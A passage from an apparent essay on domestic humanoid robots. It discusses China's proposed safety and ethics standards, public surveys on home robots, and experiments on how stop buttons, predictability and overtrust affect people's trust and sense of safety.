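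On 2 December the ministry went further and proposed nine mandatory national standards, which products must meet to be sold legally in China. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on the plan to write these standards, so they are still at an early stage. The comment period runs from 3 to 9 December, which gives families and care workers very little time to respond.

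The proposal on ethics has attracted the most attention. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes a standard that would require robots to keep reminding people that they are dealing with a robot, limit excessive emotional companionship and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Each robot would also have a tamper-proof identity code and a one-click way to turn off its emotional mode.

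That function would end a simulated friendship without stopping the robot, which could still be walking across the kitchen with a hot pan. The switch for it needs to look and feel different from the emergency stop, because a frightened person will press whatever resembles an off switch. Emergency stop buttons are normally red on a yellow background, so the emotional switch should use other colours and sit somewhere else.

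Rules on physical stopping are more likely to appear in the planned standard for mechanical safety. In *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, Stan (2026) lists the remaining subjects as electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. Stan also reports that UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard, so they too are shaping rules for their own products.

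Separate ethics guidelines from the science ministry, dated 30 November, come closer to requiring a real stop. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary. The guidelines concern research and development and set out principles, but they don't specify stopping times or final postures. A designer could therefore follow them by fitting a button that makes the robot collapse, unless the mechanical safety standard rules that out.

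## Judging whether safe stopping earns public trust

To test the claim that trust in domestic robots depends on a reliable stop, we have to distinguish trust from perceived safety and trustworthiness. Trust is what people expect the robot to do, perceived safety is how safe they feel near it, and trustworthiness is how much trust its actual behaviour merits. These can differ, since a family may be too afraid to use a robot that meets every rule on stopping, or may welcome one that stops badly.

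In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that moves a sharp tool at high speed close to a worker, who would feel constant stress even if the system could prevent every injury. The paper links perceived safety to six factors: context, comfort, familiarity with robots, trust, a sense of control, and predictable, transparent behaviour. A stop button most directly affects the sense of control, so even with a perfect one, people may still feel unsafe because of the other factors.

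Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, turn this feeling into a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). When the person and the robot are both standing still, the score is ((d − 0.46) / 3.24)^ρ, where d is the distance between them in metres and ρ varies from person to person. At 1.7 m, someone with a ρ of 1 would score 0.38, a relaxed person with a ρ of 0.5 would score 0.62, and a cautious person with a ρ of 2 would score 0.15.

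The example robot could hit all three of them if it fell. Pandey and colleagues suggest a lower ρ for people who are already comfortable with a robot, which would let it come closer, but a walking robot should keep its full distance even when its owner is relaxed around it.

### Why people refuse a home robot

Surveys mostly measure whether people want a robot, which depends on more than trust. *Smart Home 2026* (Rohleder, 2026) describes a telephone survey of 1,159 people aged 16 or over, which the German digital industry association Bitkom conducted in June and July. When asked whether they could in principle imagine using a humanoid robot at home, 18% said "definitely", 30% said "probably" and 27% said "definitely not".

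In January 2025, YouGov polled 1,247 American adults online about household robots in general and found that 38% were interested in having one (*Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot*, 2025). The table compares the concerns in the two surveys.

| Subject | Germany, humanoids | United States, household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | No figure | 43% worry about family members' safety |
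| Privacy | No figure | 48% worry about privacy and data security |
| Price | No figure | 60% worry about cost |
| Usefulness | 41% would find a humanoid a real relief in daily life | 49% worry about reliability and performance |
| Control | 53% worry about giving up control in their own home | No figure |
| Appearance | 46% would find a humanoid at home uncanny | No figure |

The Americans surveyed ranked safety fourth among their concerns, behind price, reliability and privacy. A better stopping system would not resolve the concern about price, because about three quarters would pay at most $5,000 and 1X's NEO costs $20,000. It might ease the concern about reliability, although some respondents may have been thinking of robots that only vacuum, which can't fall on people.

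The German figure on control is more relevant to stopping, but giving up control at home could mean anything from having a robot ignore a stop command to having it move kitchen items without being asked.

Safety seems to matter more when people picture a large humanoid. When the consultancy Altman Solon asked people about advanced humanoids at home, their main concerns were physical danger and intimidation. Respondents were evenly split on whether they would feel comfortable, and they preferred soft models to taller, more imposing ones.

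Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, showed 76 people in the United States and Britain pictures of humanoids and of special-purpose machines, such as a stairlift. In the second of their two studies, 58% of the 36 participants preferred the special-purpose machines overall, and about a fifth considered humanoids unacceptable. Participants worried that a humanoid carrying someone on the stairs might stumble or run out of battery, and designers should plan for both failures. Others mentioned hackers and cameras.

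The researchers also asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help them, and all six said no. PC Gamer used one panellist's reason as its headline, *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'*. A stop that makes the robot collapse would not protect this person, who could not get out of its way.

Meeting a robot may change people's minds. *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a survey in which 78% of people were negative about humanoids, but 88% of the few who had interacted with one had a positive experience. The article does not give the survey's country, sample size or question wording. People who seek out robots may already like them, and they can enjoy meeting one without learning much about whether it would stop safely.

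### Workers and householders

People tend to be more comfortable with robots in industry than elsewhere. In late 2025, the automation company Hexagon commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* reports that 63% would be comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses. The survey's definition of a robot included machines that build products (Cleanzine, 2026), so many respondents may have pictured a fixed robot arm.

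People also accept robots in somebody else's warehouse more easily than they accept working next to one. According to TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*, 46% of the survey's British respondents said having a robot colleague would be frightening.

A warehouse worker has protections that do not depend on trusting the robot. The employer has a legal duty to keep the workplace safe and can train everyone to use the stop. A union or works council can ask for the record of falls and press for barriers. Bitkom advises companies to involve their staff early, take their worries seriously and offer training.

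Employers' enthusiasm for humanoids is a poor guide to how workers feel about them. Silicon Saxony's *Bitkom* (2026) reports that 68% of German industrial companies see benefits for occupational safety in humanoids, but the companies' managers may not work beside the robots themselves. Workers also cannot send a robot back, so the fact that they keep coming to work is not evidence that they trust it.

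A householder can return the robot but has no safety representative. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, point out that anyone might encounter a domestic robot without training. One family also sees too few stops to judge how reliable they are. Among families that press the stop button once a week for a year, about 59% would see no failure if the stop fails 1% of the time, and about 95% would see none if it fails 0.1% of the time.

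Most owners of the worse robot would therefore have the same experience as most owners of one that is ten times more reliable. For their trust to reflect the difference, families need test results or an independent body they believe.

### Does a stop control raise trust?

The closest experiment to a direct test used a simulated robot arm that fed a person with a spoon. Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023), in *Do it my way!*, gave participants three levels of control: none, stopping the arm by pressing a key, and stopping it and adjusting its position. After a stop, the arm drew back to its starting position and waited for the participant to press another key. Each person tried all three levels and rated trust and comfort from 1 to 5. Seventeen people took part, and the analysis covers 15 of them.

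| Control | Average trust | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 1.83 |
| Stop | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| Stop and adjust | 3.47 | 3.43 |

The stop alone provided about 85% of the total increase in both ratings. It raised trust by 0.93 points, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. Because only 15 people took part, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

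Participants also knew which controls they had, 11 of the 17 came from software engineering, and nobody had a real spoon near their face. They were less comfortable when they watched from the viewpoint of the person being fed (2.60) than from the carer's (3.04). A relative who buys a robot may therefore be more comfortable with it than the person it looks after.

The larger problem is that Kapoor and colleagues varied whether the robot had a stop, not how reliable the stop was. The simulated arm also could not fall over. Their results support the idea that people trust a robot more if they can stop it, but do not show whether people would notice or care that one stop works better than another.

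Experiments that test this on a real walking robot are hard to find. One design would randomly assign people to a robot with no stop, a robot that kneels when they press the button, or a robot that falls into a safety harness. The researchers would then ask participants about trust and measure how close they are willing to stand to the robot. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the feeding study, the experiment would need about 25 people in each group. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 per group.

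In another study, *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept the off switch the same and varied who controlled the robot. They described four versions of a wheeled household robot to 21 people, who rated how much in control they would feel on a five-point scale. The table shows the differences estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Who controls the robot | Change in sense of control, compared with full control by the user |
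|---|---|
| The robot acts alone, as the user taught it | −0.9 |
| The robot acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | −1.9 |
| A professional operates it remotely | −2.0 |

All four versions had the same off switch, so a switch alone isn't enough to make people feel in control. Participants wanted even more control in risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. However, the sample was small and included only people aged 18 to 34, and feeling in control is not the same as trust.

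People sometimes trust whoever is holding the stop button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved beside robot arms while other people held red stop buttons. In one session, a dancer glanced at the button holder as the arm kept moving. When the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, the holder pressed the button, and the arm froze with a loud clunk. The holder then said "sorry". If pressing the button feels like something to apologise for, people at home may hesitate to stop a robot in front of guests.

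### Predictable movement and explanations

Pandey and colleagues also ran an experiment with 61 people, mostly students, and a wheeled rescue robot. About half played casualties and rode on the robot while the rest watched. People felt safer when they found the robot predictable and consistent. But the researchers varied its speed and whether a person was steering it, and didn't directly vary its predictability, so people who already felt safe may have rated it as more predictable. Those who rode on the robot felt less safe after repeated rides, which is evidence that familiarity doesn't always help.

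In a 2022 experiment, Akalin and colleagues had 27 young adults play a quiz with a robot and changed the robot's behaviour to make them uncomfortable, less in control or distrustful. All three changes lowered perceived safety. Brief unpredictable behaviour that did not disrupt the quiz did not affect it.

That last result may not apply to a walking robot, whose safest response to a stop command can look alarming. The example robot may need to step nearly 0.6 m forward after someone presses the button. A person who doesn't expect this could think the stop has failed, and then run or press the button again. A manufacturer can prepare people by showing them a real stop before they take the robot home, and the robot can announce that it is stopping.

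People may also lose trust in a robot because it stops correctly. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) describes an experiment in which people carried a table together with a robot. The researchers recorded an interaction failure whenever someone steered the robot too close to an obstacle and it stopped to avoid a collision. The robot had worked as intended, but the stop interrupted the person carrying the other end. A yellow light warned of a possibly dangerous position, which gave people a chance to understand why the robot might stop.

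There is less evidence on explanations. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues cite research in which people considered robots more trustworthy if the robots explained their actions, but explaining a failed stop is different from explaining an ordinary action. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) looks at whether a robot's expressions and sounds can repair trust. Before the trials, participants considered supervised robots safe enough for construction work but were unsure whether robots in general could be trusted.

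After a robot falls, an explanation such as "I slipped because the floor was wet" is more useful than an apology, because the owner can then keep the robot off wet floors. An apology may restore trust without making another fall less likely.

### Trusting the robot too much

In 2016, Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

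People may follow a robot without trusting it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues note in *More Than Trust* (2024) that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust. The volunteers may have followed the robot because it was the most obvious guide in the smoke, or because they assumed the experimenters would keep them safe. They had also just met the robot, whereas an owner has months to learn a robot's faults.

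A stop button could lead people to trust a robot too much and take more risks with it. Suppose the button prevents 80% of the injuries a robot would otherwise cause, but parents then let their child play near the robot ten times as often. The expected number of injuries would double (10 × 0.2 = 2). These figures are invented, but 80% may well be too high for a robot that can fall in 1.1 s.

A reassuring label can have a similar effect. Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the FDA, the US medical device regulator. Several participants gave this as a reason to trust the robots, which existed only in AI-generated pictures. A buyer could likewise trust a robot too much because of a real certificate that covers its electronics but not its balance.

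Many people find human-shaped robots unsettling. In the Hexagon survey, 27% of Britons preferred machine-like robots and 14% preferred human-like ones. But some participants in Radka and colleagues' study preferred the most human-like models. Even people who dislike a lifelike robot may expect too much of it, for example that it will notice a crawling child as a person would.

Researchers can use a stop button to measure whether trust in a robot is too high or too low. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022) describes a planned study in which participants watch a robot attempt nine tasks with an 80% success rate. They press a red button if they feel unsafe or expect the robot to fail. Participants trust the robot too much if they let every failure happen, and too little if they keep interrupting attempts that would have succeeded. Manufacturers could run a similar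 test with buyers, using videos of good and bad stops.

### When should robots enter homes?

Agility Robotics wants to start in warehouses and factories. Its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, argues in The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* that they are a natural place to begin because industry has been learning to work around dangerous robots since the 1960s. The best argument for starting there is that a warehouse can keep people out of reach while engineers count falls and correct the causes. At a public event in Pittsburgh, Digit smiled and waved at visitors from behind crowd-control barriers, so people could enjoy the robot without relying on it to stop safely.

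The weakness of starting in warehouses is that success there may not carry over to homes. A million safe hours among trained adults on flat floors would provide almost no evidence about safety around toddlers, stairs or bath mats. Public acceptance may not carry over either. Semafor reports a survey in which most people said they would be comfortable with robots in a grocery stockroom, but only 39% with robots at a self-checkout. Agility also sells to industry, so putting warehouses before homes suits its business.

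1X is selling its NEO robot to homes early and using remote workers to help with chores the robot has not learned. The best argument for this is that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real homes, and that a soft 30 kg robot does less harm while it learns than a 66 kg one would. Using a robot may also build trust. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, none of the participants trusted the robot less after using it, and some trusted it more. But that robot had wheels, while NEO walks and sometimes falls. A participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* felt safe with the robot because it was "so steady on the wheels".

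Remote help also gives a stranger access to the home, and a remote worker cannot react in time to prevent a fall. Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market* reports that 1X has announced an update meant to reduce human involvement, but describes privacy as an inherent risk of such robots. Yang and colleagues' estimates suggest that replacing the operator with the manufacturer's software would barely increase owners' sense of control (from −2.0 to −1.9). Letting owners teach the robot would help much more (−0.9), provided they cannot teach it to exceed its safety limits.

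A third view is that safety and trust come more from the relationship between a robot and the people around it than from fixed limits. Jae-Seong Lee, the critic of the home robot standard, comes closest to this view in IEEE Spectrum, asking whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. This view explains why the same stop can reassure one person and frighten another, and why designers should test it with older people as well as engineers.

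The weakness of relying on people's relationship with a robot is that a good relationship can make them careless, and some of the people at risk have no relationship with it. A visiting toddler, for example, has not learned how the robot behaves and still needs fixed limits, which an inspector can measure. Designers can adapt the robot's voice, warnings and pace to each person, as long as they don't loosen those limits when someone becomes more confident around it.

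All three approaches would allow walking humanoids in the home, but Lemaignan et al. (2026) question the reasons given for the human form, including the claims that it is the most efficient form for human workplaces and that only humanoids can do everything people do. A company that wants to sell a heavy walking robot to families should therefore have to show what benefit the legs add, as well as how safely the robot stops.
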